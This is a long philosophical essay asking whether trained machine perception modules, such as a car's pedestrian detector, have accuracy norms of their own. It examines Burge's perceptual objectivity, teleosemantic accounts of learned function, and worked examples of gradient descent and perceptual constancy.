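# Do artificial perceptual systems have accuracy norms of their own, or only the aims of those who deploy them?

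## What it means for a perceptual system to be wrong

A perception module is a trained component that turns sensor input into states or outputs about the surroundings, for other components or people to use. Cars, phones and hospital scanners contain such modules, and engineers routinely call their outputs right or wrong and publish their error rates. Philosophers of mind have long asked what justifies calling what eyes and brains produce right or wrong, and some now ask the same about machines.

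Suppose that at dusk, on an empty road, a signpost casts a long shadow across the lane in front of a car. The car's pedestrian detector puts a box around the shadow in the camera image and outputs "person", and the planning software applies the brakes. (Philosophers would call the planner the detector's consumer, meaning the component or person that acts on a representation.) Almost anyone would call the output an error, but it is harder to say what makes it one. The passengers' dislike of the sudden stop doesn't, because they might have disliked it just as much if a real person had stepped out, and then the output would have been right. The detector need not have malfunctioned either, since it ran the same arithmetic on the shadow that it runs on people.

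### Accuracy conditions and accuracy norms

The detector's output can be an error only if it has an accuracy condition, a way the world must be for the representation to be correct. Misleading the planner is not enough. *The Contents of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a car in the driveway that misleads you into thinking your neighbour is home, even though a parked car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The detector's output might likewise be just one more link in a causal chain. If the output "person" does have an accuracy condition, the obvious candidate is that a person now occupies that patch of road. If nobody does, the output is a misrepresentation, a state that represents the world as being a way it is not.

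Some philosophers deny that even human perceptual experience has accuracy conditions. Charles Travis, whose view the same entry describes, holds that seeing merely presents a scene. Suppose you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and take them to be having an affair. If you are wrong, the error is in your interpretation, for which seeing only supplied the material. Someone could treat the detector the same way. Its output is a number, which can be accurate or inaccurate only when an engineer takes it to mean that a person is there.

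Even if the output has an accuracy condition, it may not fall under an accuracy norm, a standard by which a system does well when its representations are accurate and badly when they are not. If we toss a coin and let heads stand for rain tomorrow and tails for a dry day, the result will either match the weather or not, but a coin that comes up heads before a dry day has not done badly at anything.

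Philosophers of language have debated for decades whether a correctness condition implies an "ought", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) surveys the debate. Paul Boghossian argued that if "green" means green, a speaker applies it correctly only to green things, and that this immediately implies truths about how the speaker ought to use the word. His opponents accept the correctness condition but reject the "ought". On their account, calling a use of the word "correct" may only classify it as true rather than false. Normativists reply that correctness is always a normative notion. They argue that calling a performance of the Moonlight Sonata correct says more than that the pianist played those notes.

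The opponents' point has some force for a detector, because its outputs can be sorted in many ways, such as by whether a person was present, whether anything solid was present, or whether it was a Tuesday. A norm, in the sense needed here, has to single out one way of sorting as the measure of how well the detector is doing, but it need not impose a duty. When biologists say that a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, they mean that it is malfunctioning, not that it has broken an obligation.

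### Three questions about one shadow

We can ask separately whether any accuracy norm applies to the detector, where such a norm would come from, and whether it would be the detector's own. A norm is the detector's own if it would still apply even after everyone stopped interpreting the detector's outputs or caring about them.

Where a standard comes from does not settle whose standard it is. A kitchen thermometer that reads ten degrees low fails a standard set by its makers and users, and hardly anyone would call that standard the thermometer's own. A child's standard for using the word "green" also comes from other people, since she learns the word from her parents, but when she calls a red apple green, the mistake is hers.

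A trained system can be under an accuracy norm that is not its own, because accuracy may be the aim of its deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to use. One carmaker may want its detector to report a person when, and only when, a person is there, perhaps because the brakes, the headlights and the event log all use the same output. That detector is under an accuracy norm that comes from the carmaker's aim. Another carmaker may want few injuries and few complaints, and accept whatever pattern of false reports achieves that. If its detector reports a shadow as a person, the falsehood of the report matters to the company only through its effects.

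### Why correlation leaves no room for error

Knowing what a system's internal states carry information about is not enough to pick out its misrepresentations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes three conceptions of representation. On the least demanding, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, which is whatever it statistically depends on. The output would then mean "person" because it tends to occur when people are present. Machine-learning researchers often work with this conception, and it serves them well. To show its limitation, the review gives the example of a person in prism glasses that flip the image. Her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, yet she reaches to the left for an object on her right.

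Jerry Fodor named the underlying difficulty the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces it through a crude theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if a cat's presence is always what causes it. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to believe that a cat is present. On the crude theory, her state never represented cats. At best it represented "a cat or a small fox", so her belief is true. The theory widens the content in this way to cover every apparent mistake, so it cannot account for error.

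Suppose that of every hundred "person" outputs from the detector, ninety-five occur with a person present and five with a person-shaped shadow. Given the output, the probability of a person is 0.95, and the probability of a person or a person-shaped shadow is 1. The output correlates more tightly with the disjunction, which was true on the road at dusk. The problem is especially clear with Fred Dretske's notion of indication, on which a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and has a probability of one given the state, so nothing can indicate what is not there. Comparing networks does not help either, because measures of how similarly two models organise their inputs are themselves measures of covariance, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Two detectors might group images alike because the same shadows set off both.

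Many philosophers hold that a system can represent things only if it can get them wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies this condition to computational systems and gives the example of a neural network that outputs the wrong label because it represents two different inputs as the same. But what makes the label wrong? In an online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one speaker argues that an image classifier that takes a raccoon for a cat is mistaken only by our standard that it should pick out real cats. A commenter disagrees and ties error to prediction. Someone who takes a cow at night for a horse will expect a flashlight to reveal a horse, and will be wrong about that.

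The commenter's test works best for systems that make predictions. If the car's tracking software mistakes a shadow for a person and predicts that it will move a step to the left by the next frame, but the shadow stays put, the prediction is wrong whether or not anyone notices. A detector without tracking makes no such prediction. Even the tracker is wrong only about the next camera image, which falls short of being wrong about people.

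### The frog and the black dot

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a frog. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) that a frog will starve when surrounded by food that does not move, and will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. If an experimenter slides a black dot past the frog and it snaps, the question is whether its visual state was wrong.

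The frog's state was wrong if it represents a fly or frog food, but accurate if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, even though the frog got nothing to eat. A bit of meat on a string shows the difference between the first two contents, since it is food but not a fly. In the pond these properties mostly occur together, so correlation can't determine which one the state represents.

Appealing to natural selection does not obviously settle whether the frog's perceptual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Fodor argued that if all the flies in a frog's surroundings are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa, then snapping at flies was exactly as adaptive as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Defenders of teleosemantics, which explains what a representation is about by the functions of what produces or uses it, give conflicting answers. Ruth Millikan appeals to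 the mechanism that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching mechanism fed its ancestors when food was there, so on her account the state represents frog food. Karen Neander appeals to the visual system that produces the state. She argues that this system does not respond to nutritional value and so cannot have evolved to respond to it. On her account the state represents something small, dark and moving, so the black dot causes no error.

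The detector's output can likewise be interpreted as "person", "something to brake for" or "upright dark shape of human proportions". Under the last interpretation, its report of the shadow was accurate. Anyone who says the detector was wrong therefore has to explain which interpretation is correct and why a standard of accuracy applies to the output.

### Three notions of function

Most accounts of how a perceptual system can be wrong appeal to function, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. These accounts use three notions of function, which give the detector different standards or none.

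A thing's etiological function is to produce the kind of effect whose past occurrence explains why the thing was selected or kept. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts, so pumping is their function. A heart that has stopped still has that function. The selection need not be evolutionary. Dretske appealed to conditioning, and David Papineau to learning.

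A part's role function, a notion that goes back to Robert Cummins, is what the part contributes to a capacity of the whole, whether or not it is supposed to do so. The detector's response to people helps explain how the car brakes for people, and its response to shadows likewise helps explain how the car brakes for shadows. The notion of a role function alone gives no basis for calling the second contribution a failure.

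The deployment function of a system, or by extension of one of its parts, is the purpose people design, deploy or use it for. Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, gives the example of a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions. Its function is to answer them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next piece of text.

Whether the detector has an etiological function depends on how it came to respond as it does. Developers gather a large set of road images, and human annotators mark the people in each one. The network begins with arbitrary weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns pixels into a score *p* between 0 and 1. A training objective, usually a loss that the learning algorithm is designed to reduce, measures how far the score is from the annotator's label *y*, which is 1 for a person and 0 for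 none. A common choice is *L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]. For a shadow labeled 0, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 2.30, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.11. The algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many images. The developers don't write a rule for telling people from shadows. Landau and Keren describe how early layers in image classifiers may come to respond to edges and later layers to parts of objects.

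The loss compares the detector's score with the label, so the score is checked against the actual street only through the annotator's judgement. If the annotators had marked shadows as people, the same procedure would have produced a detector that reliably draws boxes around shadows.

### Original and borrowed meaning

An encyclopedia contains information only because people write and read it for that purpose. Philosophers call its meaning derived, or borrowed from its interpreters, and many contrast it with the original meaning of thoughts, which depends on no interpreter. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) tests this contrast on a vending-machine part that accepts US quarters. Some metal slugs also trigger it, by the same physical laws. He argues that only the shared intentions of its designers, builders, owners and users make it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug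 detector. Suppose a drinks company in Panama chose the same device to accept quarter-balboas, which, if minted between 1966 and 1984, were indistinguishable from US quarters to standard vending machines. Accepting a US quarter would then be an error, although nothing inside the device had changed.

The same argument applies to the pedestrian detector. If an artist installed it in a gallery to switch on a lamp whenever a human-shaped shadow crossed the wall, the output that was an error on the road would be correct. Dennett extends the argument to people, denying that there is any deeper fact about what human mental states mean. He names Fodor, Dretske, John Searle, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge among those who disagree. One can accept his conclusion about the coin detector without accepting his claim about people.

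His example also leaves out learning, which may matter. Engineers designed the coin detector's discriminations, whereas the pedestrian detector acquired its own through feedback. A device may also correct itself. The essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* locates a correctness condition in an artefact's compensating mechanisms as well as in its designers' intentions, because those mechanisms work to keep the artefact tracking the same thing. A detector that checked its camera against radar, and adjusted itself when radar found nothing solid, would treat its responses to shadows as faults without an engineer watching. But someone chose the radar check, so the question of where the standard comes from remains.

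### Four positions

Burge holds that accuracy is what he calls a natural norm of perception, one that applies whether or not anyone sets or accepts it. A module that really perceives would fall under this norm whatever its makers wanted. Teleosemanticists who extend their theory to machine learning hold that training can give a module's states the function of carrying information about people, much as natural selection gave the frog's states their function. Williams appeals instead to designers, deployers and users. On this view, the shadow report is an error because of the detector's current purpose, whatever its training rewarded.

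The remaining position is that machine perception has no accuracy standard of its own. Writing about language models in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that grounding, the connection between a state and what it is about, is an achievement of organisms to which things matter. Someone who extends that argument to the detector can still call the shadow report wrong, but only by the standards of the people in the car and the company that sold it.

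## The view that accuracy is perception's own standard

Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, holds that accuracy is perception's own standard, not one derived from evolution or from anyone's purposes. He made the case in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), a book on what a creature needs to represent the physical world. In *Perception* (2022), he analysed the structure of perceptual representations and distinguished perceiving from thinking.

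### Getting something right

We can describe almost any state as accurate or inaccurate. In *Origins of Perception* (2010), a lecture that Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese, Burge gives the example of DNA, which we could say represents an organism's bodily form more or less accurately. Biologists would lose nothing by dropping such talk. Burge argues that vision science is different because vision scientists try to explain how we see our surroundings accurately and when we fall into illusions, and they can't do that without the notions of accuracy and error. Since science is our best guide to what kinds of things exist, he concludes that perceptual states have accuracy conditions as part of what they are, whether or not anyone interprets them.

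*Burge on Perception and Representation*, a blogger's report of a talk, describes how Burge applied the test to a mercury thermometer. The mercury level varies with the temperature, but we can explain the level without asking whether it is accurate. Burge therefore denies that the mercury represents the temperature in his sense, though he allows that people may talk as if it did.

Burge says the representational function of perception is to represent accurately. As he told Carlos Muñoz-Suárez in the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". Seeing a hawk may help an animal escape, but escaping also requires a response. Burge denies that the representational function is biological, chiefly because an inaccurate perception can help an animal survive.

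The standard that goes with this function is a natural norm, so it applies whether or not anyone accepts it. The standard for how a heart should pump is natural in this sense, unlike the rules of chess. A spider that misjudges the distance to its prey has fallen short of a natural norm even if no creature ever thinks about it. Burge sides with those who say that correctness implies a norm. Gross points out in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation* that, on this view, nature must contain norms that biology doesn't account for.

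### How constancy works

Not every sensory state falls under this norm. Burge contrasts perception with sensory registration, in which a state merely depends on some condition, statistically or causally, and may have the biological function of doing so. Plants register light in this way, and Burge says a water pump registers the level of the liquid in the same way. In his view, perception is distinguished by perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a feature of the world as the same while the sensory input from it varies.

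Size constancy shows why this takes more than a reliable sensor. In an image from a level camera, a person's height *h* depends on their real height *S* and distance *D* by the formula *h* = *fS*/*D*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, here 1,000. An adult 1.8 metres tall takes up 180 pixels at 10 metres and 90 pixels at 20 metres. A toddler 0.9 metres tall also takes up 90 pixels at 10 metres. The system therefore can't distinguish a distant adult from a nearby toddler by image height alone. Vision scientists call this the underdetermination problem, and it arises for the retina as well as the camera.

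The system can solve the problem with a second clue. If people stand on a flat road, their feet appear lower in the image the closer they are. The feet of someone at distance *D* lie *y* = 1.5*f*/*D* pixels below the horizon, which is 75 pixels for the adult at 20 metres and 150 for the toddler at 10. Combining the two formulas gives *S* = 1.5*h*/*y*. The system can now calculate a height of 1.8 metres for the adult at any distance, and 0.9 metres for the toddler.

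But the calculation relies on an assumption about the world that is sometimes false. If the toddler climbs onto a wall 75 centimetres high, the child's feet appear 75 pixels below the horizon, where the distant adult's feet would be, so the system represents an adult 20 metres away. The principle that usually gives the right height has produced an illusion, and we explain both results by comparing the system's estimate with the person's real height. Burge thinks that explanations of this kind give accuracy its place in vision science.

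Lightness constancy works the same way. Gross gives the example of a newspaper, whose black print reflects far more light outdoors than its white background does indoors, yet still looks black. Suppose the paper reflects 80 per cent of the light and the ink 5 per cent. If the paper sends 80 units of light to the eye under a lamp and the ink sends 5, they send 8,000 and 500 in sunlight a hundred times as strong. The ratio stays at sixteen to one, so a visual system that works with ratios can ignore the change in lighting. But the ratio alone doesn't determine which shades the two surfaces have. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge’s Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe a theory by Alan Gilchrist and colleagues on which the visual system settles this by treating whatever reflects the most light as white. This rule gives the right answer for the newspaper but the wrong one when the brightest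 surface in view is grey.

Burge uses the term "objectification" for this separation of what is out there from what is merely happening at the receptors. Complicated processing doesn't guarantee objectification. An ant that has wandered away from its nest can return in a nearly straight line by keeping a running total of its steps and turns, which is known as path integration. Burge argues that in many animals this calculation uses registrations of effort and joint strain, and that no state in it represents space. A salmon finds its breeding ground by swinging its head from side to side and heading for the side where the chemical trace is stronger. Gross suggests we might even credit the salmon with a constancy, since it keeps to its course while the water around it changes, but Burge doesn't count this constancy as perceptual.

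The salmon example illustrates an awkward feature of the view. Burge says that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has perceptual constancies, but he does not offer this as a definition. He says the "if" is trivial, because a constancy counts as perceptual only when it involves representations with accuracy conditions. The "only if" is mainly an empirical conjecture about the perceptual systems that now exist. He declines to distinguish perceptual constancies from others without mentioning representation. As Gross observes, this means that constancy can't settle disputed cases, which include machines.

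### Why not reduce accuracy to biology?

Burge's main opponents hope to explain representation by biological function. He calls them deflationists and counts Dretske and Millikan among them. He argues first that their project lacks a motive. He told Muñoz-Suárez that it began with the suspicion that words like "representation" and "perception" were unfit for science until someone had explained them in terms of physics, chemistry or biology. Since the 1970s, however, vision science has become a rigorous discipline that uses "representation" in its most basic explanations, and a successful science does not need philosophers to justify its terms.

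Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, replies that one can want a reduction without thinking the mind is disreputable. How far the sciences fit together is an open question, and a sensible way to investigate it is to test whether the properties one science describes are nothing over and above those another describes. Gross adds that even if psychology is respectable as it stands, unifying psychological and non-psychological explanations may require relating the terms of one to those of the other. Even if a reduction is optional, as Burge's argument suggests, it may still succeed.

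Burge also argues that deflationism blurs a real division in nature between sensing and perceiving. If a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, then a bacterium's sensitivity to light represents light in the same sense that human vision represents a face.

Vicente grants that the two differ greatly but denies that this rules out a biological account. The difference might be one of degree or complexity, and even if it is one of kind, perceptual representation could be a special biological kind. On Burge's own account, perceptual systems are distinctive because they compute a stimulus's probable causes in the outside world, as the camera system does when it works out someone's height. Burge accepts that sensory registration can have biological functions, and Vicente sees no reason why the products of these more elaborate computations can't have them too.

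Peter Schulte took up this suggestion by adding constancy to teleosemantics, so that only states produced by constancy mechanisms would count as representations. Gross objects that Schulte's theory is circular if Burge is right that we can't say what makes a constancy perceptual without mentioning representation. This objection depends on Burge's claim, though. Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, credits Burge with helping to make constancies a major topic in the philosophy of mind, and if that work can describe them in neutral terms, a teleosemanticist can use the description to draw the line where Burge wants it. The blurring argument works against theories that count every useful correlation as a representation, but it does not rule out a more demanding biological notion of representation.

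### What follows for a machine

Burge mentions simple artefacts, such as thermometers and water pumps, and classes them as cases of registration rather than perception. None of them has to recover a scene from an ambiguous image. Applying his view to a learned vision module therefore extends it by inference.

Much in Burge's view favours extending it to artificial systems. He doesn't require perceivers to have language, concepts or beliefs. He counts bees and spiders as perceivers, and he allows for an animal whose vision represents only lightness or colour, without any spatial relations. Ganson and colleagues also trace the tradition in vision science on which Burge relies to machine vision, where researchers wanted a robot to represent its surroundings accurately so that it could function properly. David Marr, the most influential figure in that tradition, thought of human vision on this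 model. If we explain the toddler on the wall by saying that the brain misrepresented a child's size, it seems arbitrary to refuse the same explanation when a camera system makes the same mistake for the same reason.

One could answer that accuracy helps explain the camera system only because an engineer wanted accurate heights and wrote the formula to produce them. That answer suits a hand-built system better than a trained one, whose developers may never learn how it compensates for distance. But they did choose the labels and the loss, so their interest in accuracy may still explain why the system compensates for distance.

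Burge also holds that what a state represents depends on its history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, his general thesis, anti-individualism, is that the nature of most representational states depends partly on relations to things outside the individual. For perception, these include causal relations to the environment, which Burge told Muñoz-Suárez may lie in the individual's own learning or in the evolution of its species. A detector trained on photographs of people has at least an indirect causal link to people, and it need not lose that link when its use changes. Suppose a shadow sets off the detector in the artist's gallery. If the detector perceives, and still represents a person, Burge's view implies, against Dennett's, that the output is still inaccurate, however well it suits the artist.

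Whether the detector represents a person at all is less clear. According to Gross, Burge holds that an animal's needs and way of life rule out far-fetched interpretations of its perceptual states but can't decide whether a frog sees a fly or a small, dark, moving thing. To decide that, we have to look at what the perceiver can discriminate and at the constancies those discriminations are part of. There would be little reason to say that a detector represents people as such if it could never tell them from upright shadows, and its report at dusk might even be accurate.

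The label "person" may also come too late in the processing to count as perceptual. In *Reply to Block* (2014), Burge explains that a visual system can represent something as a body or a face only by first attributing features such as shape and motion to it. He thinks some higher-level categories probably arise within vision, while others, such as economic recession, belong to thought alone. If "person" falls outside perception, any perceptual error the detector makes would have to lie in an earlier state that represented a solid, upright body where there was only flat road.

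Burge also requires the perceiver to be a whole individual. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, he describes constancies as capacities of individuals. The processes behind them are unconscious and belong to subsystems, but according to a review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that the resulting perceptions are necessarily states of the whole organism. They help it do things it does as a whole, such as eating, navigating and mating, and let it represent goals, obstacles and threats. The detector corresponds to a part of an animal's visual system, so the candidate perceiver would be the car.

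The car meets some of Burge's conditions. It coordinates its steering and braking, and it uses the detector's output to avoid obstacles. But someone else chose its destination, and it is not obvious that a pedestrian in the road is an obstacle to any activity of the car's own. The case is even weaker for software that counts pedestrians in stored video, since it has no body to coordinate. It could run the same network as the car, with the same perceptual constancies, and still have no accuracy norm of its own, because there would be no individual to do the perceiving.

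This requirement is controversial even for people. Ganson and colleagues mention John McDowell's view that the representations vision scientists describe belong to subsystems that make perception possible, and are not themselves perceptions. Burge replies that the scientists say they are explaining perception and that they test their theories against what people report seeing, which makes sense only if the theories describe what the person perceives. Nobody can test a theory of the car's vision or a bee's that way, because neither can report what it sees, so the case for both has to rest on behaviour.

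### Does constancy mark the border?

Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, objects that Burge draws the border by stipulation. Smell and taste show few constancies, so Burge concludes that they are largely non-perceptual, and he says much the same of feelings of heat and cold. Schwarz suggests that our sense of temperature does sometimes misrepresent how hot an object is. He also points to Bayesian models, which describe perception as combining sensory evidence with prior probabilities. He says these models are very successful and use a notion of content that goes beyond correlation but isn't tied to constancies. If he is right, a machine could have accuracy conditions without the constancies Burge requires.

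Ganson and colleagues use vision science to challenge the border. Burge's argument links constancy mechanisms to what they call constraints, which are assumptions, such as that the road is flat, that a visual system needs when its input is too poor to determine what is out there. They argue that a visual system can rely on constraints without having constancy. Seeing distance from a pair of flat retinal images takes constraints, yet psychologists, they say, recognise no distance constancy of the relevant kind. Burge says there is one, since we can see a red circle and a blue square as equally far away. Ganson and colleagues reply that if any such stability counts as constancy, then so does recognising the juniper in a gin as someone gradually dilutes it, and taste would count as perceptual after all.

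Constancy can also occur without constraints. When a fruit fly turns its head, the image of its surroundings sweeps across its eyes just as it would if the world had moved. The fly has to tell the two apart because it turns to follow movements of the world, and would otherwise keep reacting to its own turns. It can do so using signals about its own movements, which supply the missing information, so its visual system need not assume anything about the world.

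Their most telling example is convergence, the inward turning of the eyes towards a nearby object. If two eyes 6.5 centimetres apart both point at something straight ahead, and their lines of sight meet at an angle of 7.4 degrees, trigonometry puts the object about 50 centimetres away, without any assumption about the scene. Burge himself treats convergence as a clear case of perception. He argues that the distance is still underdetermined, because the geometry can't guarantee that there is an object where the lines meet. Ganson and colleagues reply that the distance to that point is still fully determined.

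The example matters for machines because engineers can often choose whether a system infers a quantity or measures it with a better sensor. A car that estimates distance from a single camera must rely on assumptions about roads and bodies, while a car with a laser rangefinder can measure it. If perception begins only where the data are insufficient, there is a stronger case that the camera car perceives distance and falls under an accuracy norm, which is hard to believe. Burge could say that even the laser car has to infer what is reflecting its laser, but that wouldn't explain why its measurement of distance should matter less.

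Ganson and colleagues also doubt that constancies give content a role in explaining behaviour. They borrow a test from Dretske, who asked whether an animal's behaviour depends on what its sensory states indicate. A rat that has learned to find treats near white walls will stop seeking out white walls if the treats stop appearing there. A bacterium that swims away from heat would keep responding the same way even if its sensory state came to indicate something else. Ganson and colleagues argue that an instinctive reaction is just as inflexible even when a constancy mechanism produces the state that triggers it, so the state's content explains nothing about the behaviour. The same would hold for a car whose detector stops learning once the car is on the road.

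Burge can reasonably reply that vision science explains how perceptual states arise as well as what animals do with them. Content might be essential to the first explanation even if it adds nothing to the second. To explain why the camera system mistook the toddler for an adult, we need to know what the system represented, whether or not the car's response to "adult" was fixed at the factory.

### Vision built for action

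That answer assumes that vision scientists are right to describe vision as a way of getting the world right. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, argues that the success of their theories can't establish this, because Marr's framework already assumes it. She points to a rival approach in computer vision called active vision, whose practitioners build systems for particular visually guided actions. One of her examples, from a textbook by John Frisby and James Stone, is a surveillance system that turns a camera to follow a suspect without identifying what it is following. Active vision has also inspired much research on living eyes. If it succeeds too, we can't infer that vision's function is to represent accurately just because theories that assume so have succeeded.

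The surveillance system by itself shows less than this. It can work without recognising the suspect, but it still has to track the suspect's location, and a defender of Burge could say that it represents that location. The defender could instead agree that the system merely registers the location, and insist that human vision does more.

Springle therefore also challenges the evidence that human vision does more. Experiments on size constancy give different results depending on what the experimenter asks. When people report how large a distant object looks, they tend to give a size somewhat below the real one, which psychologists call underconstancy. When they report how large it really is, they get it right or overestimate. Carl Granrud found that children show this difference only once they can reason about the effects of distance, which they learn to do between the ages of five and ten.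 He concluded that full size constancy at a distance comes from judgement, not perception. In a 1902 experiment, Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange cords on a table so that the cords looked parallel, and people set them further apart at the far end. Springle takes such findings to show that the function of constancies is probably not to capture objective sizes and shapes.

These results count against the idea that vision represents objective sizes accurately, but they give less support to the claim that vision has no accuracy conditions. The sizes people report seeing are much closer to the real size than to the size of the retinal image, so vision compensates for distance, though incompletely. And a representation of size can be systematically too small, in which case it has an accuracy condition and fails to meet it.

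Simpler animals give Springle a stronger case. Burge holds that frogs perceive, but Springle cites Neander's finding that scientists who study the frog's brain rarely say what its neural states represent or speak of misrepresentation, though they do call responses appropriate or inappropriate. Burge bases his view on what science requires, so it is a problem for him if these scientists don't need the notion of accuracy.

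Springle suggests replacing accuracy with appropriateness. In her view, perceptions work like instructions, which are appropriate if carrying them out would meet the perceiver's need. For the car, this standard would often give the same result as accuracy, since braking for a shadow on an empty road meets no need. But if the shadow hid a deep pothole, the instruction to brake would be appropriate even though no person was there. Her standard also requires a perceiver with needs, and a car's need to avoid potholes is hard to tell apart from its passengers' need to arrive safely.

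## The view that training gives a module the function of representing accurately

If teleosemanticists are right that learning can confer functions, training may have given the output of a car's pedestrian detector the function of carrying information about people, even if the car has no needs of its own. When the detector classified a shadow as a person, its output would then fail to perform that function, whatever the car's passengers wanted.

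### Recruitment by learning

Fred Dretske offers an influential account of how learning could do this. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* explains it by separating the cause that triggers a movement from the cause that connects the trigger to the movement. When a bird snaps up a fly, a state of its visual system triggers the snap. The state is connected to snapping because it already tended to occur when flies were around, and snapping on those occasions brought food, which strengthened the connection. Learning put the state in control of the movement because the state indicated flies, and Dretske holds that the state thereby acquired the function of indicating them, which it can then perform badly.

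Something similar happens on a small scale inside a detector. Suppose one unit outputs a signal *s* of 1 when it detects a leg-like shape and 0 otherwise, and the detector computes its score from *s* alone, as *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*ws*)). The weight *w* starts at 0, so every image gets a score of 0.5. With the log loss given earlier, the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is (*p* − *y*)*s*, and the algorithm subtracts the slope times the step size from *w*. An image with legs and the label 1 gives a slope of −0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight rises to 0.5, and the next leg-like shape scores 0.62. If that shape belongs to a café table and its label is 0, the slope is 0.62 and the weight drops to −0.12.

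With many images and smaller steps, the weight settles near the value at which these pushes cancel out. If annotators marked a person in nine of every ten images with leg-like shapes, that value is about 2.2, which gives those images a score of 0.9. If the shapes had appeared equally often with and without the label, the weight would have ended up near zero. The unit therefore controls the score because of what it indicates, as Dretske's account requires.

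Buckner argues that Dretske could not explain what a state indicates and also leave room for error. In his early work, Dretske said that a state represents whatever it was perfectly correlated with during learning, so misrepresentation can occur only afterwards, in new surroundings. On that account, if the output "person" came with a person every time during training, giving that output for the shadow on the road is a clear error. Buckner objects that learners make mistakes while they learn, and that people go on learning for decades. A detector's learning period may have a clear end, since engineers can freeze its weights before the car goes on sale, but a network that starts with arbitrary weights still makes mistakes during training.

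Dretske later relaxed the requirement, but allowing looser correlations brings back the problem of the frog and the black dot. The detector's leg unit correlated with people, with pairs of upright bars and with the annotators' labels, and Buckner's argument implies that nothing in Dretske's account determines which of these the unit represents.

### One network or many?

Natural selection works on populations. Frogs with slightly different eyes lived at the same time, some left more offspring than others, and the offspring inherited their parents' eyes. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the detector's weights, usually works on a single network, and it involves no reproduction or death.

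The closest thing to variation in gradient descent is a set of hypothetical networks whose weights differ slightly from those of the current network. If *w* now stands for the whole list of weights, a small change *δ* alters the loss by roughly *δ* · ∇*L*(*w*), where the gradient ∇*L*(*w*) lists the slope for each weight. By calculating the gradient once, the algorithm in effect compares the current network with all these neighbours. It then moves to one of the better ones, *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *η* is the step size. The new weights stay in place until the next step, and this persistence is the counterpart of inheritance.

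Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training a form of artificial selection in which low loss plays the role of fitness. The one crucial difference they see is that mutations are random, while training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They argue that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes optimise something, so it makes sense to speak of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right about randomness. If mutations in frogs had been biased towards better eyes, frogs would still have those eyes because of what the eyes did.

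The lack of rivals looks more serious, because an etiological function depends on actual past effects, and a network that never existed had none. But the gradient depends on what the actual network did with actual images. The weight on the leg unit rose because the unit responded to legs in a photograph that an annotator had labelled "person". We can describe the calculation in terms of neighbouring networks, but we don't need them to explain why the weight is now large.

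Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a definition of function that needs no population. The etiological idea in its most general form, which Shea credits to Larry Wright, lets in too much. A gas hose that goes on leaking because it poisons everyone who comes to mend it would have the function of emitting gas. Shea replaces the general formula with a list. An output *F* is a stabilised function of a system *S* if one of three things has systematically stabilised the production of *F*:

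- its direct contribution to the evolutionary success of systems that produce *F*;
- its contribution, through learning, to *S*'s disposition to produce *F*;
- where *S* is an organism, its direct contribution to *S*'s persistence.

The clause about learning applies to individuals. Someone wearing goggles that shift the whole scene by 15 degrees at first misses what she reaches for by nearly that much, but her reaching adapts over repeated attempts. This adaptation requires no selection among people who reach differently. Shea also counts cases in which a near miss, or the bad results of doing something else, strengthens a disposition. This suits gradient descent, which changes the weights in proportion to the mismatch between a score and its label and leaves them unchanged when the two already match.

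Training does not give every part of a network a function in this way. If a weight makes no difference to the loss on any training image, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is always zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the weight at its arbitrary starting value. Nothing the weight later does on the road explains why it is there.

### Task functions and the experimenter's money

Shea thinks that explaining behaviour by what a system represents works best when learning or evolution has stabilised an outcome that the system also achieves robustly. He calls an outcome *F* a robust outcome function of a system *S* if *S* produces *F* in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A task function is a robust outcome function that is also either a stabilised function or something people intentionally designed the system to produce. Marking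 people in images could qualify. A good detector marks seated children and adults in raincoats, in glare and in drizzle. A slightly brighter picture of the same child wouldn't count as a different input, because any mechanism that responds to one picture is likely to respond to the other.

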